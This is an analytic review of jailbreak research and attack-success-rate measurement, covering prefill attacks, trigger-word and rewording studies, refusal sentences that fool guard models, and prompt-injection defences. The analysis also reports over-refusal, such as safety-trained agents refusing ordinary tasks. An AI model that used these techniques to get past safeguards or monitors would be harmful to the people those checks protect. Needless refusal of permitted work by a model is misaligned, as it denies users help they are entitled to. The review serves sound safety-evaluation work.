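Whether a reasoning model will refuse can often be predicted before it has done much thinking. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models on difficult harmful and harmless requests, without prefill. Given one request the model would refuse and one it would answer, a probe on the activations at the first thinking token ranked the refused request higher 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself predicted the outcome much less well. When the researchers kept the first fifth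 of the thinking and let the model continue from there several times, the continuations usually led to the same outcome.

The models may make many of these decisions early because the requests are easy to judge, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. But thinking didn't reliably improve the harder decisions. Turning thinking on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. By contrast, in Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic tests, longer reasoning usually protected OpenAI's models from misleading examples.

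Different training can make a model's resistance last longer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured how much training lowered the log probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Its method increased the average reduction between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, and the model resisted prefill better. *SAVeR²* (2026) found that a model trained to reason about safety diverged strongly from the base model throughout its answers to harmful requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding, which spread the effect of the safety training over the assessment instead of concentrating it in the first few tokens.

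The divergence measure counts any difference in the predicted text, including format, so greater divergence does not necessarily mean better judgement. *ShallowDefend*'s model differed from the base model starting at the first token, partly because it put off answering while the base model answered at once.

### An early decision and a crude one

*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues' work for the claim that refusal depends on "superficial lexical patterns" at the start of the answer rather than on a deep understanding of malicious intent. The evidence doesn't support that contrast. Qi and colleagues measured where in an answer safety training takes effect, and a model would produce the same results whether it chose its opening by judging the request carefully or by reacting to one alarming word. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) more cautiously concludes that such evidence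 doesn't show that safety as a whole is merely an added filter.

How well a model resists prefill is separate from how well it judges requests. Suppose one model judges every request perfectly, but only before it writes its first token. A second model refuses any request that contains the word "bomb", and checks for the word again before every token. Prefill defeats the first model every time. The second resists prefill whenever the request contains "bomb", but it also refuses to explain how to make a bath bomb and will help someone plan a poisoning. Ranking the two by resistance to prefill would put the second model first, even though its rule is worse.

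The 99.4% jailbreak success rate against Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence of how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, but it does show that the model rarely recovers once someone else has begun its answer. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization explain this better than a surface cue in the request does, because continuing the text conflicts with refusing, and ordinary safety training includes few examples of that conflict. Adversarial vulnerability in the narrow sense also explains it poorly, since one short opening works on nearly every request without a search. To find out what in a request leads a model to refuse, researchers have to vary the request itself, as Kwon did in a separate test of whether models respond to harm or to trigger words.

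## Rewording requests without searching for a weakness

Researchers can vary a request's alarming words and its harmfulness separately to find out which makes a model refuse. They should also choose the wordings without looking for ones that fool the model, because a search for failures is likely to find some whichever explanation is correct.

Several studies from 2026 come close to this design. They show that surface cues affect refusal, and that the size of the effect varies widely across models and kinds of training.

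### Harmful requests without trigger words

Kwon sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained a trigger word (one that sounds dangerous). The word list covered eight subjects, including violence, weapons, drugs and fraud. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench. The harmless prompts that sound dangerous came from XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The other harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

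Kwon preregistered the design, fixed the word list and labels before seeing any results, and wrote no new prompts, so nothing in the test was tuned to the model. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 120 prompts in each group. The harm score comes from a probe, as in Kwon's prefill tests.

| Prompts | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | 100% | 0.983 |
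| Harmful, without trigger words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, but sounding dangerous | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless and ordinary | 8% | 0.035 |

The model refused every harmful prompt, with or without trigger words. But it also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

Kwon summarized the results with a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of refusal (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of answering):

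log odds of refusal = b + 5.12 × harm + 2.20 × trigger words

Harm and trigger words are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and b is a constant. Each weight is added to the log odds of refusal, which multiplies the odds by e raised to that weight. Harm multiplies the odds by about 167, and trigger words by about 9.

The order of the weights is more reliable than their size. The model refused every harmful prompt, so the observed odds of refusal in those groups are infinite, and an ordinary fit would keep improving as the weight for harm grew. The finite value of 5.12 must depend on a penalty for large weights, and a different penalty would have given a different number. The penalty probably lowered the other weight too. In the two harmless groups, the odds of refusal are 1.44 (0.59/0.41) and 0.087 (0.08/0.92). They differ by a factor of about 17, which corresponds to a weight of 2.8 without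 a penalty.

The XSTest questions in that comparison differ from the Alpaca instructions in more than their trigger words, so Kwon treats the measured effect of trigger words as an upper bound.

A refusal rate of 100% also leaves no room for trigger words to raise it. So Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with trigger words, 59% of those without, and 12% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The weights were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for trigger words, so harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 and trigger words by about 1.7. If each group again had 120 prompts, the standard error of the 7-point gap is about 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

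### What a word list misses

Some of the harmful prompts that contained no trigger words from Kwon's list still sounded alarming, such as requests about destroying a boss's car and committing insider trading. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) count "commit insider trading" as a cue. They also found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests are nearly identical to another request in the collection. A model could therefore recognize the usual phrasing of such requests without relying on any word on the list.

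The probe's results depended heavily on the prompt collection. Its average harm score was 0.97 for AdvBench prompts but only 0.49 for the harmful prompts in XSTest, which are phrased differently. It scored XSTest's harmless prompts lower, at 0.21, so it wasn't just detecting frightening words. When Kwon trained a probe on harmful prompts from two collections, it gave higher scores to the harmful XSTest prompts but wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless ones, up from 12%.

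Kwon's test is good evidence that these two small models don't depend on a short list of words to refuse harmful requests, but much weaker evidence that they judge harm independently of wording.

A smaller experiment kept the request the same and changed the user's apparent intent. Kwon wrote 24 requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as how to get into a locked phone, and gave each one to Qwen2.5 1.5B in three versions. The model refused 33% of requests when the user gave an innocent reason (it was their own phone), 62% when they gave no reason, and 71% when they gave a harmful one (they wanted to read an ex-partner's messages). The model responded to intent, but it still refused a third of the innocent requests and answered more than a quarter of the harmful ones. These rates are rough because the experiment used only 24 requests and one model.

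### Changing one word

Kwon's main test compared different requests, so the groups could also differ in topic and severity. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, changed single words within the same request. They tested eight open models from four families, with up to 27 billion weights.

In one experiment, researchers added an unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered. Refusal rates rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. When the researchers asked one of the models in a separate chat which word had been inserted by accident, it could often identify the word. Its refusals rose even on prompts where it did so reliably.

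The model may have misread the request and then correctly judged what it thought the user was asking, rather than reacting to the word alone. In a related test on harmless prompts, the added word was treated as part of what the user wanted in 98.6% of the refusals. A person might also wonder why a question about gardening ended with the word "bomb".

Synonyms largely avoid this problem because they leave the request intact. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. As a control, they replaced a word that had little effect on the model's activations, and refusal changed by at most 2 points.

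The same kind of replacement reduced refusal of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points. A guard model's harmfulness ratings for the responses rose by at most 0.04, so many of the additional answers probably contained little dangerous content. Zhang and colleagues could find no suitable synonym for about a quarter of the harmful prompts. Sometimes the alarming word also states the harm, as "bomb" does in a request to build one. Refusing because of that word may then be correct, and an experiment can't remove it without changing the request.

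The synonym test still involved some search, because the researchers used activations to decide which word to replace. The results therefore show the effect of replacing one well-chosen word, and replacing a random word would probably reduce refusal less. The choice of synonym mattered less than the choice of word. In another test on harmless prompts, replacing the chosen word with a random suitable synonym still reduced refusal by 4 to 24 points.

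Zhang and colleagues also scored the words in each model's vocabulary by how far each word moved the model's activations towards refusal. The rankings for seven models correlated with the ranking for the eighth, Qwen3.5 4B, at 0.36 to 0.76. Sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models. The models therefore share some sensitivities to words and differ in others. The shared sensitivities might come from similar safety data, but the researchers did not test whether safety training caused them.

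### Rewriting the whole request

Golchin and Wetter report a much larger effect. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite harmful requests to remove alarming words and phrases while preserving the intent and all the relevant details. The requests came from AdvBench, with near-duplicates removed. They gave the original and rewritten versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. A rewritten request succeeded if GPT-5.1, acting as judge, rated the answer both unsafe and usable in the real world, while an original request succeeded if the answer was rated unsafe.

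The table gives average attack success rates (in percent) for the original requests and for a single rewrite made without feedback from the model being tested. StrongREJECT is another collection of harmful requests, which the researchers did not use when designing the method.

| Collection | Requests | Original | One rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86 | 87.54 |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55 | 79.10 |
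| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54 | 88.06 |

Golchin and Wetter conclude that trigger words and phrases largely drive refusals. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the rewrites also moved the requests into fictional settings such as games. Fiction alone can weaken refusal, for instance through competing objectives. Separating the two effects would also require rewrites that only removed the alarming words and rewrites that only added the fiction. Zhang and colleagues' much smaller effects, on different models and prompts, suggest that removing one alarming word accounts for only part of the drop in refusals.

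The judge also received a description of the original malicious purpose, while the model received only the rewritten request. The same text could have come from someone designing a game, so helping with it might sometimes be reasonable. But the judge also rated nearly all of the unsafe answers as practical outside the fiction. A model with a good understanding of harm should have recognized at least some of the time that its answer would work in the real world, whatever the user's purpose.

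A single rewrite therefore shows that refusal depends heavily on how a request is presented. Presentation includes vocabulary, setting and apparent purpose, and of these only vocabulary is clearly a surface cue.

In a separate experiment, Golchin and Wetter gave the rewriting model its failed attempts and had it try again. After three to five versions, depending on the collection, attack success rates were between 90% and 100% for every model. This procedure is a search, even though it uses ordinary language and few attempts, because it revises the requests that failed. The higher success rates therefore show how easily an attacker can find a wording that works, but are less informative about how a model responds to rewording in general.

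### The past tense

In an older study, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion made a much smaller change. They reworded harmful requests as questions about how people used to do something, to test whether models would still refuse. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the same requests after one rewording. With 20 attempts per request, at least one attempt succeeded for 88% of the requests.

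The 57% figure is more relevant to shortcuts, because the 88% also reflects repeated attempts. Even a single rewording changes the meaning somewhat, since a question about the past can sound like a question about history. Rewording requests in the future tense was less effective, so a change of tense alone doesn't explain the result. The model may have learned that historical questions are usually harmless, which is true but doesn't justify giving out dangerous instructions.

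GPT-3.5 Turbo could learn to refuse past-tense requests when Andriushchenko and Flammarion included examples of them in its fine-tuning data. This is consistent with mismatched generalization. The models tested are now old, so the result is mainly useful as an early example of how a simple grammatical change can expose a gap in safety training.

### How safety training teaches models to refuse harmless requests

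If safety training teaches a model to react to surface cues, the model should also refuse harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this with harmless versions of harmful training requests. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about legally retrieving documents from a filing cabinet.

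Before safety fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.63% of these harmless requests. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary harmless examples had most of the weight in training, it still refused 71.37%.

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse almost anything, so these figures alone don't show that the model had learned specific cues. After fine-tuning with about 22,000 general harmless examples, the same Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems. There is better evidence in the fact that refusal fell from 71.37% to 45.38% as the harmless requests were gradually reworded to resemble the training data less. This suggests that similarity to the training requests accounted for a good part of the effect.

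The researchers then replaced the 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless ones that closely matched the harmful requests. Refusal of mathematics problems fell to 0.99%, but attack success rates on three collections of harmful requests rose by about 2 to 7 points. The matched examples probably helped because the same phrases now appeared with both refusals and helpful answers, so the phrases no longer predicted which response was right. Annotators' habits had created a similar link between words and labels in the sentence-pair data.

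### The stock refusal sentence

The form of the refusals in the training data matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but varied the refusals, which usually combine an explanation with a stock sentence declining to help. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench requests answered |
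|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Polite greeting, then explanation | 44% | 2% |
| Varied refusal sentences, then explanation | 55% | 2% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% |
| Explanation only, naming the harmful action | 80% | 4% |

Leaving out the stock sentence nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts the model answered, without making it answer more AdvBench requests. But on another set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6%.

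The polite greeting did almost as much damage as the stock refusal, even though it contained no refusal, so the problem seems to come partly from giving every harmful request the same opening. A model needs to use more of a request's meaning to explain what is wrong with it than to produce a fixed opening, which only requires detecting that the request belongs to the harmful group. A few alarming words may be enough to detect that.

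Kim and Kim tested this link by adding the stock sentence to training responses only when the request contained one chosen keyword. Responses to the other harmful requests contained only an explanation. They repeated this for five keywords and tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per keyword. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts answered.

| Keyword in the harmless prompts | No stock sentence | Stock sentence tied to this keyword | Stock sentence tied to another keyword |
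|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 70 | 80–86 |
| Kill | 82 | 76 | 80–86 |
| Money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| Steal | 64 | 52 | 64–70 |
| Shoot | 88 | 72 | 88–90 |

The model answered fewer harmless prompts containing a given keyword when training had tied the stock sentence to that keyword. This is direct evidence that safety training can create a trigger word, because the researchers changed the training data and the refusals changed with it. But the effects are modest. Most of the large drop for "money" also occurred when the sentence was tied to another keyword. Only 6 points were specific to "money", a difference of three answers out of 50 prompts.

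Kim and Kim's results also suggest that refusing harmless requests and complying with jailbreaks can have different causes. On four collections that include jailbreaks, the Llama model trained only on explanations complied with 20% of harmful requests on average, compared with 21% for the one trained with the stock sentence. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 15% and 16%. If jailbreaks worked mainly by avoiding the cues behind these false refusals, the models that relied less on the cues should have complied with noticeably fewer harmful requests. The models were small and received little safety training, so the result may not hold for commercial models.

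### A shortcut in guard models

*When Refusal Looks Safe* links the shortcut in guard models, which check conversations for harm, to an imbalance in their training data. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, 10,651 responses to harmful prompts count as refusals, and none is labeled "harmful". In GR-Train, another training set, only 0.58% of such refusals are labeled harmful. A guard can therefore learn that a response containing a refusal is safe, whatever else it contains.

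To test this, the researchers added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged, so the responses were still harmful. They counted how often at least one of three refusal sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless, and ran the same test with three sentences that were not refusals. The table gives the percentage of all harmful responses whose verdict changed.

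| Guard | Training data | Refusal added | Other sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72 | 0.71 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71 | 4.98 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96 | 5.67 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57 | 5.28 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93 | 3.55 |

WildGuard originally caught only 67.38% of the harmful responses, so a refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Refusals in particular had little effect on the guards trained on data from Aegis2. That data includes 5,200 safe responses added to it that handle harmful prompts in various ways, such as explaining the danger or offering different help. We would expect this pattern from the training data, but the guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that these examples caused it.

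This is among the best evidence of a shortcut in a safety system. The researchers identified the cue from the training data, added it without changing the harmful content, and compared it with control sentences. Suppressing a small set of components in seven guards also cut the average share of changed verdicts from 16.39% to 3.44%, while the guards' ability to recognize genuine refusals hardly changed. The guards could therefore recognize a refusal without treating it as proof that the whole response was safe.

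### Agents trained to resist hidden instructions

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as email and files, and an attacker can hide instructions in what it reads. Some developers train models to resist these prompt injections. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested three such defences on difficult attacks and on harmless text that used words such as "bypass" and "override" in their ordinary technical sense.

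| Model | Defence | Harmless text refused | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.0% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 70.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 24.6% | 26.7% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 54.5% | 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 36.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.6% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 0.2% | 68.0% |

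On Llama 3, StruQ and SecAlign made the model refuse more harmless text and fewer attacks. Li and Zhao attribute both errors to models learning to recognize suspicious words instead of the threat itself. The false refusals fit that explanation well, though the main set had only 61 harmless samples. The attack figures are harder to interpret because the test counts only refusals as detection, so a model that ignored the hidden instruction and continued with its task would be scored as missing the attack.

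The researchers also gave the agents 97 ordinary tasks, and many failures came at the first step, before the agents had read any outside content. Suspicious words in that content therefore could not have caused them. The models trained with SecAlign refused to take the first step in 46% to 47% of the tasks. The models trained with StruQ rarely refused, but about 70% of their first actions were malformed. Defence training may have damaged the models' ability to use tools, which is a different fault from reliance on a cue.

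Meta SecAlign had almost no false refusals and completed nearly as many of the ordinary tasks as the undefended Llama 3 model. Li and Zhao tested it with different categories of attack, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. Even so, training a model to resist hidden instructions evidently doesn't have to make it refuse ordinary technical language.

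## What an attack success rate measures

Li and Zhao's results depended partly on their decision to count only refusals as detection. Every attack success rate depends on choices like this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual formula as

ASR = (1/n) Σ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one attempt t ≤ K], summed over the n requests

Here qᵢ is a harmful request and yᵢₜ is the response to attempt t. J is the judge, a person or program that scores a response 1 if it counts as a success and 0 otherwise. The term in the sum is 1 if any of the K attempts on a request succeeds, so with K = 100, a request counts as broken even if 99 attempts fail.

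An attack success rate depends on the requests, the number of attempts, the judge and the system under attack. The system includes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

### More attempts against the same policy

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model's policy stays the same and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392.

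An average success rate also hides how the successes are spread over the requests. The table compares two invented models.

| Attempts per request | Model that answers every request 1% of the time | Model that always answers one request in 100 and never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 90 | 60% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a shift of this kind in Llama-2 chat models. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. A single response succeeded around 20% of the time, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. More randomness made success less likely on many requests but raised the chance on others from practically zero to a small one, and a small chance is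 often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

Repeating a plain request can therefore produce a success rate similar to a jailbreak's. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and it answered 83% of them at least once. An earlier study using the same requests had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests weren't clearly harmful, so the 83% overstates how unsafe the model was. Even so, the 88% may partly reflect the repeated attempts rather than the jailbreak method.

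Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 AdvBench requests. When they made each request once, Llama-2 7B answered none of them. When they collected 100 responses to each request at their software's default temperature, one of their judges found at least one success for 50% of the requests. When they checked informally by hand, the figure was about 42%. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, a 50% success rate over 100 attempts would mean that chance was about 0.7%. A test that made each of the 50 requests once would then find no successes about 70% of the time.

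Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out. They do not establish how many of the extra successes were incoherent responses that the judge misclassified. In any case, researchers should compare a jailbreak that uses 100 attempts with 100 repetitions of the plain request.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors care about future patients as well as those in the trial, and a claim that one model is safer than another also covers requests that weren't tested. The researchers argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared under two conditions.

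The first condition for comparing two attack success rates is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates measure quantities worth comparing. If a new drug's two-year survival rate is higher than an old drug's three-year rate, that doesn't show the new drug is better. One study reported that its method, which varied the model's settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama-2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But the new method had 392 responses per request that could count as a success, while GCG had one.

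Nguyen and colleagues showed that such choices can easily reverse a ranking. They attacked Vicuna with a fictional story and with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request. The table gives success rates under two sets of rules.

| Rules | Fictional story | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one response for the story, up to 25 for rewriting | 32% | 64% |
| Revised: up to five responses for each | 66% | 16% |

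Under the revised rules, rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. Those rules also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. The researchers ran each version only once.

The second condition is measurement validity, which requires each rate to accurately measure what it is supposed to estimate. A rate can fail this condition because of the requests used. The 160 requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Without any jailbreak, the reported success rate was 31% for Llama-2 7B and 52% for Vicuna. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed requests. The study had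 reported attack success above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but even a model with an excellent policy would have answered some of these requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers make explicit what an attack success rate is meant to measure by specifying what counts as harmful, which population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker can do. Few papers define the population. In AdvBench, for instance, near-duplicate requests give extra weight to whatever its makers happened to repeat.

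### Mistakes by the judge

A judge can miss real successes and count failures as successes. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (share of real successes recognized) × α + (share of failures wrongly counted) × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. For the first model, it recognizes 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, it recognizes 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model appears 14 percentage points safer, even though the two are equally safe.

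Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful behavior, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges' error rates can also differ between attacks. A meaningless string may be more likely than a readable prompt to produce a confused answer that a judge mistakes for a harmful one.

Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to eight attacks on three open models. The simplest judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a Qwen3 model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The table gives average success rates in percent.

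| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Fictional story | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| All eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

Translation ranked best of the eight attacks under the first two judges and worst under Qwen3. Of the 50 Vicuna responses to this attack that the researchers examined, 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

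The classifier scored translation much higher than Qwen3 did and stories much lower, so the judges differ in more than strictness. The table shows that a ranking of attacks may change with the judge. Determining which judge was usually right would require independent labels for the individual responses.

### Random variations of a prompt

Best-of-N jailbreaking is useful for studying attempts and judges together. The attacker randomly changes a prompt and submits each version until the model complies. The attempts are independent, as the simple formula assumes, because the attacker learns nothing from the failures. But each attempt is much less likely to succeed for some requests than for others.

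Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models this attack on the physics of particles that cross a barrier when heat gives them enough energy. The chance that one response to a varied prompt is harmful is

p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T))

Here α is a barrier specific to the request, η is a further barrier that depends on the random variation, and T is the temperature. Across requests, α follows a normal distribution. For a given request, η follows an exponential distribution whose rate varies by request. Five numbers describe a model under a given attack: the average and spread of α, the average and spread of the logarithm of that rate, and the correlation between α and that logarithm.

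If the attacker samples one response per variation, each request matters only through its average chance of success, q:

share of requests unbroken after N attempts = average over requests of (1 − q)^N

The table works this out for three invented requests.

| Attempts | Easy request (q = 10%) | Medium request (q = 1%) | Hard request (q = 0.1%) | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
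| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The easy request accounts for most of the early success, but after 1,000 attempts the rest of the curve depends entirely on the hard one. A model that gives a harmful answer to one variation in 1,000 will rarely give one by accident, but an attacker who makes several thousand attempts will almost certainly get one. Rare errors on noisy pictures leave image classifiers open to attack in much the same way.

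Earlier studies had reported that the share of unbroken requests falls as a power law as the number of attempts grows, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Biroli found that the line bends. For Qwen2.5 3B, the slope steepened from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli fitted the five-number model to data from up to 100 variations per request and used it to predict the share unbroken at up to 10,000. For two Qwen chat models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Another law, from earlier in 2026, was off by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9.

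Most of these tests added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the model itself. Random changes to the letters of the prompt gave curves of the same form with different parameters. Biroli didn't test paraphrases or attacks that adapt to earlier responses.

### The hardest requests and the worst judgements

A test set is finite, so after enough attempts only its hardest request remains unbroken. From then on, the share of unbroken requests falls exponentially at a rate set by that one request. Other researchers had reported such a change as a second law of jailbreaking. But when Biroli drew smaller sets from the same 400 AdvBench requests, the change came after fewer attempts, which is consistent with its being an effect of test set size. A developer who fits a curve to estimate how many attempts a model can withstand may therefore be measuring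 a handful of unusual requests.

The choice of judge also determines which requests count as the hardest. Biroli used two judges, a guard model called Granite Guardian and the classifier that accompanies HarmBench, then labelled 500 responses from Qwen2.5 3B by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts.

| | Granite | HarmBench classifier | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses counted as successes | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.12% |
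| Counted successes that were harmful, by the human audit | 14% | 79% | 88% |
| Requests (of 400) never broken in 10,000 attempts | 0 | 5 | 39 |

According to Granite, the attack eventually broke every request, but in the audit of the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Biroli estimates that Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to these requests. At that error rate, a request would appear broken within 100 attempts 76% of the time even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Making more attempts therefore raises the chance of a judging error as well as the chance of a harmful answer.

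The stricter judge, the HarmBench classifier, made the opposite error: it caught only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one judge had flagged, while Granite caught 85%. Three of the 96 audited responses that neither judge had flagged were also harmful. That sample is small, but it was drawn from about 3.8 million unflagged responses out of 4 million. Even at the low end of the confidence interval, about 1%, both judges would have missed almost 40,000 harmful answers.

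Comparisons within one study can still be informative because they keep more of these choices fixed. Under the same kind and amount of random noise, Biroli's fit gives each attempt about a 49% chance of breaking a typical request on the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and about a 1.2% chance on the chat version. Granite's errors make both figures unreliable, and the base version was tested on only 100 of the requests. These problems are unlikely to explain such a large difference, though, so training clearly made this model harder to break.

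### One attempt, or the price of success

Some organizations have begun to publish measures that depend less on an arbitrary number of attempts. For example, the security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons breaks a model's safeguards.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
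|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards within about 50 attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's within 12.

Results from Gray Swan's public contests suggest that some attempts are much more likely to succeed than others. The company lists 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each. Although 2.8% of attempts succeeded, only 1,179 people succeeded at least once. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, nearly everyone who made 200 attempts would have succeeded. Many participants may have given up early, but skill and choice of method probably matter too, so the success rate per attempt depends on who is attacking.

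FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend. In tests from July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks. An experienced tester chose 500 further combinations. The tests used 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosive; and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. The same report and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), give the costs of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

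| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choices | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two figures are lower bounds. Even if none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, the true frequency of success could be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, so a longer search might still succeed.

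The expert found far more jailbreaks than random search did, but both had their highest success rates on the same models and subjects. Across the ten model-subject combinations for Grok and Gemini, the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93. The ranking of these weaknesses therefore doesn't depend much on whether an expert or random search chooses the attacks.

Measuring how long it takes to break a model can reveal progress that a success rate misses. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had broken every leading system it tested, a success rate of 100% by that standard. Yet the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, a 42-fold increase. If the vulnerability explanation is right, this is the kind of progress developers can hope for.

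Cost estimates also have hidden parameters. FAR.AI's estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they depend on more than how often jailbreaks work. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the cost of finding one differed by a factor of 4.8. The estimate includes a correction for redundant jailbreaks, and the price of querying each model may also contribute to the gap. A high query price would make a model more expensive to attack without improving its policy.

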